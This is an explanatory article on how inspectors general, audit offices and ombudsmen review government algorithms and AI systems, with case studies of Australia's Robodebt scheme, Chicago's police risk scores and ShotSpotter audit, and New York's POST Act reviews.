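# Inspectors General, Audit Offices and Ombudsmen as Overseers of Deployed AI Systems

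## What standing watchdogs are and how they work

Inspectors general, audit offices, ombudsmen and inspectorates are permanent public bodies that examine the work of government agencies from outside the agencies' chain of command. Most are older than the software they now review. Sweden created the first parliamentary ombudsman in 1809, and the US Congress set up its audit office in 1921. They usually examine public accounts, contracts, hospital waiting times and complaints about benefits. Agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work, so the watchdogs review AI systems too. These range from short formulas, such as a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, to large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

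A standing watchdog can start examining a system at any time after launch and return to it years later, whereas a commission of inquiry usually forms after a scandal and then dissolves. The record of standing watchdogs is therefore useful evidence on the newer question of who, if anyone, could oversee the AI systems that frontier companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, continually run and update.

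### Four kinds of body

An inspector general audits and investigates one agency or government, and reports to both its head and the legislature. An audit office, usually a national one, checks public accounts and the performance of public programmes for parliament. An ombudsman investigates complaints from people who think a public body has treated them badly. An inspectorate supervises a single sector, such as prisons or schools, and often sits inside the ministry that runs it.

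The rules vary by country, so the table takes one example of each.

| | Answers to | Who appoints and removes the head | Who pays | What it may demand | Can it order a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inspector general | Agency head and Congress | The President with the Senate's consent, or the agency head; the President or the agency head can remove | Congress | All agency records; documents from outsiders by subpoena | No |
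| UK National Audit Office | House of Commons | The monarch, on a Commons vote, for ten years; removal takes a vote of both Houses | Parliament | Documents of the bodies it audits | No |
| Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman | Parliament, through a minister | The Governor-General, for up to seven years; both houses can request removal for misbehaviour or incapacity | Parliament, through the government's budget | Documents and sworn answers | No |
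| Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security | The minister | The government | The ministry | Records and interviews at the bodies it inspects | No, though some Dutch inspectorates in other sectors can impose fines |

The last column hardly varies, but the distance between the watchdog and the people it examines does. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) quotes a government lawyer, Gary Kepplinger, who argued that a watchdog is more independent the further its appointing authority is from the body under audit. Others reply that appointment by a president and senate can turn the post into a political reward. Closeness can also help, because staff who spend years on one department learn how it works.

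The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the national audit office, is at the far end of that scale. It belongs to Congress, and its head serves a single fifteen-year term that only Congress can cut short. It may look into "all matters related to the receipt, disbursement, and use of public money" (Congressional Research Service, *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*, 2026), either on its own initiative or at Congress's request.

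### The Inspector General Act of 1978

Before 1978, audit units in US departments sometimes worked for the officials whose programmes they audited. A Senate committee called this an "inherent conflict of interest", and Congress passed the Inspector General Act, which created 12 inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service counted 70 by July 2026, including seven under separate statutes. The President appoints half and agency heads appoint the rest. An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency's head, who may not block an audit or investigation except, in some cases, on national security grounds.

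An inspector general's central power is access to information. The Inspector General Act, now in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, grants a right to all records and other materials "available to" the agency that relate to its programmes. Other laws do not override this unless Congress has passed a provision that names the inspector general and limits the right. (Grand jury material has its own procedure.) For an AI system, the right covers the agency's test results, error logs, contracts and internal emails. It covers the model itself only if the agency has the model, and many agencies rent AI from a vendor that does not share the code or training data.

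An inspector general can partly fill that gap with a subpoena, a legal demand that a court can enforce, for documents and for data in any medium. The subpoena can go to a vendor but not to a federal agency, because the law tells inspectors general to use other means with agencies. The Act also gives them no general power to compel testimony. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, in *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018), backed a bill to add one, but the text that Congress recodified in December 2022 still covers only documents, data and objects. This limits an inspector general when an engineer knows the important facts about a model but nobody has written them down.

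If an agency unreasonably withholds material, the inspector general must report the matter to the agency's head, who may be the person withholding it. The complaint has force because inspectors general must keep Congress, as well as the agency head, "fully and currently informed". Every six months they write a report, which the agency head must forward to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not alter the report. The head has seven days to forward a report of "particularly serious or flagrant problems".

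GAO and inspectors general also rely solely on publicity and Congress to get agencies to change. Neither can compel an agency to act, according to the Congressional Research Service, though a report to Congress often prompts action. An inspector general who finds that a model is wrongly cutting off people's benefits can recommend that the agency switch it off, but the agency can decline.

Other provisions protect the office itself. An inspector general hires staff independently and sends the agency head a separate budget request, and the President must show Congress both that request and his own figure. In the larger departments, the office has its own account, so the agency cannot quietly spend the money elsewhere. The President or agency head must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before removing an inspector general in most cases. The President ignored this rule when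 he dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

Most inspectors general have jurisdiction over only one agency and its contractors and grant recipients. If a company sold one model to ten departments, up to ten inspectors general would have jurisdiction, each over one department's use of the model.

### A review from start to finish

Sometimes a statute requires an inspector general to review a subject or a congressional committee requests a review, but often the inspector general chooses the subject. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) describes that discretion as broad, but also points out that people have mostly judged inspectors general by arrests, indictments, savings and money recovered. Finding a faulty algorithm may produce none of these, so an office that wants to do well on those measures has some reason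 to review other subjects.

The inspector general then chooses between an audit, an inspection and an investigation. An audit usually covers a whole programme and follows GAO's government auditing standards, which require more evidence and documentation than the standards for an inspection. An inspection is narrower, and an investigation looks for misconduct by particular people. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs used all three to examine waiting times, with an audit across a regional network of hospitals, an inspection of one site, and an investigation of staff who had allegedly manipulated the figures.

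Auditors next do fieldwork, which involves reading files, interviewing officials and analysing data. When auditing an algorithm, they may also rerun old cases through it or compare its scores with what later happened to the people it scored. Congress made this work easier for US inspectors general in 2016 by exempting them from the usual restrictions on matching one agency's computer records against another's.

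Auditors usually let the agency read a draft and reply before publication. This step catches factual mistakes and puts disagreements on the record, though agencies do not always comment. For example, GAO compared the White House budget office's guidance on AI with a list of privacy risks that experts had identified, wrote two recommendations, and sent the draft to the office, which offered no comments.

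Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general who sends an agency head the final version of a document containing recommendations must post it online within three days, subject to secrecy laws. The agency then has six months to decide what it will do about each audit recommendation and twelve months from the report to finish doing it. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every half-yearly report until the work is complete. In October 2026 inspectors general were tracking more than 12,000 open recommendations and GAO more than 5,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of those are recent and on schedule, so the totals are a poor measure of defiance, but they show how much advice an agency can have outstanding.

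Audits take time. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), by the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI), whose members are national audit offices, gives an unusually full timeline. Twelve offices began choosing topics in May 2024 and started auditing in July. The last findings came in October 2025, a full draft circulated in January 2026, and the report was published in March, 22 months after the start. A single office can move faster, but a vendor of language models may still replace its product several times before an audit on that timetable is published.

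### Before launch, once, again, or all the time

The timing of a review determines which faults it can find. A review before launch examines the plan and tests the system on past or simulated cases. A one-off audit after launch can examine what the system did to real people, up to the day the auditors collected their data. In a repeated audit, the watchdog tests the same system again. Recommendation follow-up is more limited because it checks whether the agency kept its promises and may not test the system.

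In continuous monitoring, staff or software check a system's inputs and results as it runs, and raise an alarm when a figure leaves its permitted range. The agency or its vendor normally does this, and the watchdog checks whether they do it properly. Bank and nuclear supervisors go further and assign officials permanently to particular companies.

A hypothetical case shows how little a review at launch can establish. A benefits agency builds a model to choose which claims its staff should check by hand. In tests before launch, 60 of every 100 claims the model flags contain an error. Random checks find errors in far fewer claims, so the reviewers approve the model.

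Two years later, irregular work has become common in the region. The model was trained on older claims, in which an uneven income often meant a mistake, so it now flags thousands of people whose income really is uneven. Only 25 in 100 flagged claims contain an error. This is called drift, a mismatch between current conditions and the data used to train the model. Or suppose a technician updates the payments database and the model starts to read weekly wages as monthly ones. Every weekly earner's score is then wrong, even though nobody has changed the model. Or suppose the agency, pleased that 60 in 100 flagged claims contain errors, starts to suspend payments automatically whenever the model flags a claim. The model is as accurate as before, but the 40 people in 100 whose claims were correct now lose their income, when previously an official would only have spent a few minutes checking their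 claims.

The review before launch could not have found any of these failures, because none had happened yet. Continuous monitoring of the error rate would probably reveal the drift within weeks, and the database fault too if it lowered the rate. It would miss the new use, because the rate stays at 60. To catch that, somebody, such as an outside auditor, has to ask what officials do with the score. A one-off audit would catch whichever failures had already begun.

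### Criteria for auditing AI

Auditors need criteria that state how things ought to be before they can call anything a failure. They had few for AI until 2020, when the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper on machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system derives its rules from data. Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, presents it in *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed paper of its kind, and it came with a catalogue of audit methods. Some of the need for criteria was still in the future. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) wrote in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not yet meeting many machine-learning models in public decisions.

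Much of the white paper's approach is ordinary project auditing. Jan Roar Beckstrom, a data scientist at the Norwegian audit office, explains in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that an auditor can learn a lot without deep technical knowledge by asking whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. Other checks need more technical skill, such as checking whether developers tested a model on the same data they built it from, which would make it appear to perform better than it will on new cases.

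GAO published its own framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a year later. It contains 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, each with questions for auditors and types of evidence to collect. Two of the monitoring practices fit the benefits agency closely. One is to set an acceptable range of drift, and the other is to identify the conditions under which the agency may extend the system beyond its current use. The weakness of the first is that the agency picks the range, so an auditor can confirm that a limit exists and that staff respect it even if the limit is far too loose. The framework also depends on access that auditors may not have. At the forum where GAO gathered advice, experts wanted outside assessors to receive change logs and a copy of the model or its code, and GAO warned that vendors may keep a system's workings secret for commercial reasons.

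Audit offices have mostly added to these texts rather than replaced them. GAO (2026) still lists the 2021 framework among the foundations of its own AI strategy, and GAO has pointed the veterans' department to it in work on generative AI, which produces text and images. The five European offices updated their white paper in 2023. In its *Framework for the Assessment of Responsible AI*, Norway's office, Riksrevisjonen, has since drawn on both that paper and a Dutch audit framework that also covers simpler algorithms. One question in the Norwegian framework is whether the agency reassesses an algorithm's risks at fixed intervals.

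The twelve offices in the 2026 parallel audit used more than 92 questions on nine topics to assess whether governments were ready for AI. They did not test the accuracy of individual models. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. EUROSAI also found that governments did not consistently build monitoring and evaluation into their AI projects, and that the indicators they used often measured efficiency. The invented benefits agency would have scored well on efficiency as soon as it began suspending payments automatically, because it no longer needed staff to read the files.

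## Australia's Ombudsman and the Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The software applied a simple fixed formula, without machine learning. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019, and The New Daily (2023) reported that it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, reported on the scheme in 2017 and again in 2019, and it kept running after both reports. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, later examined the Ombudsman's conduct as well as that of the departments, a level of scrutiny few watchdogs have faced for their work on an automated system.

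### Income averaging

Under Australian social security law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures from employers covered whole years or periods of employment. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, divided those totals evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported at the time.

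Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 for the year. She has no work in the other 13 fortnights and properly claims benefits for them. The formula assumes that she earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have failed to report A$1,000 in each fortnight without work. Although her tax record and her reports to Centrelink are correct, the system calculates that she owes a debt for some or all of her benefit.

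The department first asked people to disprove the figures, and demanded repayment if they did not. This reversed the older practice, which Richard Glenn, then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). Officials used to find about 300,000 mismatches a year, pick the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, and use their legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under the new system, the department planned 783,000 reviews in one year and left people to find their own payslips, some from 2010, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years.

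One of Glenn's cases concerned Mr S, who had worked irregular shifts as a security guard. He confirmed his annual income online because the figure was right, but he didn't realise that the system would spread it evenly. Centrelink then told him he owed A$3,777. His former employer had gone out of business. When he supplied a breakdown of his earnings, the debt fell to zero.

### The missing legal advice

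The Ombudsman's office told Parliament that it received 331 complaints about these debts in the five months to March 2017. In January 2017 it opened an own-motion investigation, which an ombudsman can begin without a specific complaint. Its staff worked from a Department of Human Services building, met officials and received documents. After an early meeting, a department official wrote that the investigators would concentrate on how the department had implemented the system and were "comfortable with the policy position".

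A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that the legislation did not support averaging. In February 2015 Human Services told its ministers that Social Services believed the plan needed a change in the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to a cabinet committee a month later mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

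The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, traces almost hour by hour how that advice reached the Ombudsman. On 24 January 2017 Human Services sent the Ombudsman's investigators legal advice about its procedures, but none about the method of calculating income. The investigators themselves noticed that none of the advice dealt with a fully automated process. The same day, a Social Services lawyer answered a question her colleagues had asked after their first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. She advised that the department could lawfully use averaging as a last resort, but added that she was writing "on a general basis", without details of the data or the period.

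On 19 February the investigators asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging, past or present. The lawyer found the 2014 advice and told colleagues that the request covered it. Her manager agreed, and staff drafted a reply with both the 2014 advice and newer, favourable advice attached. The reply that Social Services sent on 23 February contained only the newer advice, on condition that the Ombudsman keep it private and out of any report.

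The investigators asked again the next day. They quoted the 2015 ministerial briefing, which Human Services had given them in January, and requested the advice it referred to. Social Services sent the 2014 advice on 1 March and said Human Services had since adjusted the plan so that it no longer needed new legislation. In fact, averaging had been central to the plan throughout.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman by omitting the 2014 advice in February and through the explanation in March. It classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear the evidence she had given the Commission and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It also found that an official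 at Human Services had corruptly misled Social Services in 2015, and cleared the other four people it investigated.

### Negotiating the draft

On 30 January the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report for comment. Watchdogs routinely do this to catch mistakes, but one official told colleagues that they had an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", since the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another official wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He also objected to words such as "improve", because they suggested something was wrong with the system. A meeting to settle the department's comments ran into the early hours of 3 February.

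These emails prove what the officials wanted. They are weaker evidence of what they got, since the published report contains plenty of criticism.

### The reports of 2017 and 2019

Glenn published his report on 10 April 2017. He found that letters to the public had left out the compliance team's phone number, that staff had too little training, and that people often did not realise the system would average their income. He made eight recommendations, including that the department explain averaging clearly, help people collect evidence, reconsider some of the 10 per cent penalties it had added to debts, and evaluate the system before expanding it. The department agreed to all eight.

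He was much more reassuring about accuracy. He concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services, at the time of the decision. This qualification leaves the conclusion with little meaning, because if the department knows only an annual total, dividing it evenly is always accurate in this sense. Mr S's debt of A$3,777 was accurate by this standard until he produced his own figures.

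Glenn also rejected the claim in the press that the system had a 20 per cent error rate. He pointed out that this figure was the share of people who explained the mismatch and turned out to owe nothing, and that it had been about the same under the manual process. The correction was fair, but it left out everyone who never answered the letters. A draft briefing from July 2015 put them at 60 per cent of people in the pilot, and their debts depended most on averaging. Glenn saw part of the problem and asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were too high. It had not, so he suggested that it test a large sample, including people who had not replied.

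The Ombudsman's executive summary does not address whether the law allowed the Department of Human Services to treat an average income as proof of a debt. A month earlier, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had ruled in one woman's case that an average could at most raise enough doubt to justify further enquiries. A lawyer for the department recommended accepting the decision in her case, but the department continued to average other people's incomes.

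Readers could easily mistake "accurate" for "lawful". Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises the Ombudsman's 2017 report as finding that the system complied with legislative and policy requirements. Human Services had paused the system in January to make improvements and resumed it after the report.

Two years later a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, followed up on the eight recommendations. He examined whether the departments had made the changes and whether the changes had achieved their intended outcomes, which is more than many follow-ups do. In April 2019 he announced that the departments had made "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). But none of the recommendations had been about legality. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law,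 and in November the Federal Court ruled against the practice. The government later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid the money.

### The Royal Commission's findings and the Ombudsman's defence

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. A government summary of her report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, records her dismay at the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept the scheme's legal weakness hidden. She was equally disheartened that the Ombudsman and three other bodies had failed to hinder the scheme. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant*, in The Canberra Times, quotes one of her criticisms of the Ombudsman. She said that because neither department had given a satisfactory answer on whether averaging was legal, he should have seriously considered asking the Australian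 Government Solicitor, which gives legal advice to federal bodies, or at least formally recommended that Human Services get outside advice.

The Ombudsman has a partial defence. The office can recommend but not order, and only a court can settle what a law means. Its primary function, according to a document it has since released, is the impartial handling of grievances, and many of the grievances in 2017 were about confusing letters and lost payslips. The office also relied on the departments for its documents, and a senior official deliberately misled it.

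That excuses the investigators for what they did not know in February, but it is a poor excuse for the April report. By 1 March, 40 days before publication, they had all three documents: the 2014 advice against averaging, the 2015 briefing about a change in the law, and the 2017 advice in favour of averaging, whose author had declined to tie it to any particular data. Even if nobody was candid with them, they could have seen that the documents conflicted and that the department's explanation needed checking.

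The argument that the Ombudsman's powers were too limited is even weaker. The Social Services lawyer had warned colleagues that the February request was informal, and that a formal notice under the Ombudsman Act would leave the department very few grounds for withholding anything. The investigators also did not need extra powers to check the arithmetic, because they had complainants whose debts had shrunk or disappeared once someone looked at their payslips. The deception made the Ombudsman's mistake more likely, but the larger cause was probably the initial decision to study how well the system worked without questioning the policy behind it.

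### The duty to assist

Holmes made five recommendations about the Ombudsman. The first would legally require agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation, and the second would give the Ombudsman a stronger power to obtain information, copied from the national auditor's. The other three would have departments' legal divisions oversee replies to the Ombudsman, require the Ombudsman to keep a log of communications with the agency, and let the Ombudsman refer questions to the tribunal that was about to replace the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. She also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects.

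The Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025 puts the first two into law. It began on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*, and remains in force. *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*, by Edward Fellows of the parliamentary library, notes that it goes further in some respects than Holmes asked. For example, the duty covers all of the Ombudsman's functions and also protects the separate ombudsman for tax. Investigators can access an agency's records "by remote means", as GovTech Review's *Robodebt Bill allows investigators to access IT systems* (2024) reported when the government introduced the bill.

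The opposition expected the duty to change little. In his *Second Reading Speech* (2024), Paul Fletcher said his side understood that agency heads already assisted the Ombudsman as a general practice. The events of February 2017 are hard to reconcile with that. Still, knowingly giving a federal official misleading information was already an offence in 2017, so the new duty probably matters most for officials who stay silent about a document that nobody has requested. Remote access might have let the investigators find the 2014 advice themselves. But they did eventually receive it, and neither reform would have made them act on it.

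### Cancelled payments for jobseekers

A later case gives some idea of whether the Ombudsman's practice has changed. Since 2018 Australia has run the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose benefits if they repeatedly miss interviews, applications or other required tasks. In 2022 Parliament required a human decision-maker to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payments. The computer system still cancelled payments automatically for 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*.

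Iain Anderson, by then the Ombudsman, opened an investigation on 4 February 2025 into whether the cancellations were "lawful, fair and reasonable" (*Ombudsman update on investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025), so legality was part of the investigation from the start. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), his report that August, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", found that the cancellations were not lawful.

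He also examined what officials had known. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which ran the framework with the successor to Human Services, had draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024. Anderson found that the department "chose to continue the status quo" (quoted in InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*) and had apparently passed the risk to jobseekers. The department had seen a draft of his report in July, so sharing drafts need not prevent a blunt conclusion. It accepted all his recommendations. In December he published a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), on how the agencies were remedying the cancellations and overseeing decisions by the employment service providers that deal with jobseekers.

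The office now examines legality, which it failed to do in 2017. The legal question was easier this time because parliament had recently rewritten the rule and the department had noted the danger in its own draft advice, whereas in 2017 officials insisted that averaging was lawful. The Ombudsman was no quicker to act, though. Welfare groups had warned about the framework from the start, but he did not open his investigation until seven months after the last of the 964 cancellations.

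## City inspectors general and police technology in Chicago and New York

Chicago and New York each have an inspector general who reviews the police and can recommend changes but not order them. Chicago's office oversees the whole city government and has a public safety section. New York's office, part of the city's Department of Investigation, oversees only the New York City Police Department (NYPD).

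The Chicago inspector general's most important study counted what officers found when they acted on a system's alerts. New York's inspector general has mostly read the policies that the police publish about their technology, because a city law requires it to. The systems the two offices have examined include a statistical model that scored people, gunfire-detection software, facial recognition and a robot dog, but no large language models.

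### Chicago's scores for people at risk of shootings

Starting in 2012, the Chicago police used a statistical model to estimate how likely a person was to shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions, and the police received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The model scored individuals, unlike the Dutch police's crime forecasts, which concern places.

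The model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for minor offences, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. Scores were based on people's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence and weapons offences, and whether they had been victims of shootings or assaults. A person with a gunshot wound and no arrests got no score, because the police had identification numbers only for people they had arrested. This was a serious gap, because the model was supposed to identify future victims as well as offenders.

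The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that a high risk score could lead to a visit offering social services. District commanders may also have used the scores to select people for tougher prosecution. After a visit, prosecutors could charge the person more harshly if they were arrested again. The scores counted arrests that had ended in acquittal or without any charge.

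The police also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person first arrested in 2017 had no score, and anyone who had stayed out of trouble since the last update kept their old score. Some records showed people committing crimes after their deaths. Training was also poor. One district commander thought about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police's own data showed that 16.3 per cent were confirmed members.

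Senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores. His staff checked and found that the county sheriff used them and that prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received them. The Australian Ombudsman's investigators might have done better in 2017 if they had checked what officials told them in the same way.

The inspector general did not test whether people with high scores were later involved in shootings. When he called the scores unreliable, he meant that they were a poor basis for police work. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had evaluated the first version, but when it published its results, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five.

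The police shut the model down on 1 November 2019, before the advisory came out on 23 January 2020. The inspector general's file number suggests that the office opened its review in 2018, so its questions may have encouraged the police to stop. But there are other good explanations. The federal grant ended in September 2019, and a month earlier the police still had not obtained the algorithm from the researchers, which they needed to run the model themselves. The model was also already notorious. In 2017 the Chicago Sun-Times won a long legal battle for a version of the list and reported that it included people never charged with a violent crime, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, welcomed the advisory but pointed to years of public criticism and a study that had found the databases ineffective.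 The inspector general's most practical advice was to delete the scores from police databases, remove them from written orders, and make sure that outside agencies could no longer see them.

### What officers found after 50,176 gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter is a commercial system that uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunshots and calculates their location from the time and angle at which they reached several microphones. An employee of the company then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. In Chicago, city dispatchers sent officers to the location, and the officers reported what they found.

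Chicago was ShotSpotter's largest customer, with a three-year, $33 million contract from August 2018. In December 2020 the city extended the contract to August 2023. The inspector general published *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) eight months later, too late to influence that decision.

His staff obtained the dispatch records for every confirmed alert from 1 January 2020 to 31 May 2021 and matched them to officers' reports of street stops.

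| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Officers sent | 50,176 | 100% |
| Outcome recorded | 41,830 | 83.4% |
| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Matched to at least one street stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Matched to a stop in which officers recovered a gun | 152 | 0.3% |

WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* reported that fewer than 1 in 10 alerts produced such evidence. That is correct only if alerts with no recorded outcome count as failures. Excluding them, the share is 10.9 per cent. The inspector general also kept more than 8,000 alerts that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates, a number close to the 8,346 with no recorded outcome. If these are largely the same alerts, 10.9 per cent is the fairer figure, though it is still low.

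Neither percentage measures how accurately ShotSpotter detects gunfire. Suppose that in one city 90 of every 100 alerts are real gunshots, but officers find a victim, a gun or cartridge cases after only 9 because the shooter has usually gone by the time they arrive. In another city, only 15 of every 100 alerts are real gunshots and the rest are fireworks, but officers also find evidence after 9. The inspector general's method would give 9 per cent for both cities, even though the first detector is right six times as often. The method also cannot count gunshots that the microphones missed. Measuring accuracy would require independent knowledge of when and where people fired guns, for instance from test shots.

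ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, argued in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general had audited how the police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that his data were incomplete. Both objections are fair, and he had acknowledged the gaps in the data himself. The company says its system is 97 per cent accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021), but Chicago's dispatch records are not enough to confirm or refute that figure.

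A city buying the system also needs to know whether it helps the police. The police department defended ShotSpotter as a way to learn of shootings that nobody reports. The inspector general cited a study in Washington, DC, that gave this some support. It found that only 12.4 per cent of gunfire incidents led to an emergency call, though the researchers used ShotSpotter's own data, so their estimate depends on the detector being right. He also cited a study in St Louis, where police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 per cent after the sensors were installed, but the researchers could not attribute any significant reduction in crime to them. He concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value to law enforcement. He added that if poor police record-keeping was the reason, it was preventing anyone from finding out whether the system was useful.

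His staff also searched the written accounts of stops for mentions of ShotSpotter and read a random sample of 72 that did not match any alert by number. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. In one case, a man swore at passing officers and made a rude gesture. They noticed something heavy in his pocket and searched him for a gun, partly because the neighbourhood had many ShotSpotter alerts. They found no weapon. No test of accuracy could have revealed this use of the alerts, and even a perfect detector could have the same effect on people who live where shootings are common.

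The inspector general made no recommendations, and the contract continued for three years after his study. Brandon Johnson promised to end it when he ran for mayor in 2023, and after further extensions the city stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. The inspector general deserves some of the credit, because his study probably helped by giving the system's opponents official figures. But it would be hard to show that the study was decisive, since the decision to end the contract followed an election and opponents already had their main argument from a similar analysis. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group, had published that analysis in May 2021 and found that 85.6 per cent of alerts led to no criminal case report.

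### New York's law on surveillance technology

New York's inspector general had less freedom to choose a subject. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which the mayor signed in July 2020, requires the NYPD to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies. Each policy must cover ten topics, such as what the technology can do, who may use it and who else receives the data. The NYPD must publish a draft at least 90 days before it starts using a new technology. Every year the inspector general must assess the department's compliance with its policies, describe any violations and recommend revisions.

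The NYPD published 36 drafts in January 2021. Members of the public pointed out that two terms in the drafts, "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", had no standard definition. The NYPD responded by deleting them.

The first review, the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), explains that the inspector general could not carry out the audit the law required because the NYPD's policies were so general that there was little to check police conduct against. In 83 per cent of the policies, the section on rules for using the technology had essentially the same wording. All the policies said that other government agencies could get access to police systems case by case, without naming any.

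Even so, the inspector general concluded that the NYPD had "largely complied" with the Act, because it had written something on each of the ten topics. Part of the problem was that the law asked about the unequal effects of each *policy* on protected groups. The NYPD took this literally, and in 31 of the 36 policies it did not discuss whether the technology itself might affect some groups more than others.

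The inspector general accused the NYPD of misreading the Act in one respect. The police covered several technologies with one policy, which allowed them to introduce a new product under an old policy without telling anyone. For example, it was unclear which policies applied to Digidog, a four-legged robot whose abilities overlapped with several groups of technology. The NYPD replied that many of its tools worked in the same way and that the Act did not require it to list each one.

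Interviews with the units that used the technology produced the review's most revealing findings. Facial recognition staff compared photographs of suspects with arrest photographs through a federal drug-enforcement programme's portal. They sometimes edited a suspect's photograph first to get a better match, using programs that included Microsoft Paint. The NYPD had no rules on which edits they could make and kept no log of them. Badly chosen edits can make the software pick out the wrong person. The NYPD's policy claimed that a federal study suggested human reviewers could correct the software's errors, but the inspector general's staff read the study and found that it had excluded human reviewers from its scope.

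Staff also examined software that searches social media. According to the NYPD's policy, officers saw only public information or information that users' privacy settings allowed them to see. This was true, but officers also created fake accounts and persuaded their targets to accept them as contacts. The NYPD kept no history of officers' searches and did not know whether the vendor did. The inspector general left out the product's name at the NYPD's request.

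The review made 15 recommendations. The NYPD appears to have rejected 11 of them at first, judging by the statuses in the Department of Investigation's later annual report, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). The NYPD refused to write a separate policy for each technology, name the agencies that received data, set rules for editing photographs, or audit its facial recognition searches.

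### The reviews of 2024 and the amendments of 2025

The second review, in May 2024, covered five technologies that the NYPD had introduced in 2023, including Digidog, a security robot and a device for tracking cars. The NYPD had written no new policies for them. For four of the technologies, it had added notes to existing policies, and it had placed Digidog under a policy for cameras. City & State (2024) pointed out that the inspector general had already objected to this grouping in 2022.

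In the third review, that December, the inspector general found that the NYPD was flying more drones without following its own rules on supervision and chain of command, amNewYork reported. The published policy also did not reflect that officers outside one specialist unit were flying drones. In its reply, the NYPD (2025) accepted all ten recommendations, a sharp change from 2022. But all ten asked the police to update the policy document, so where practice differed from the policy, the police could comply by rewriting the policy to match.

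The law calls for an audit every year, but the inspector general had published only these three by the end of 2025. The office's two 2025 reports covered the NYPD's own social media posts and a database of alleged gang members, though part of the second report examined the database's impact and use policy.

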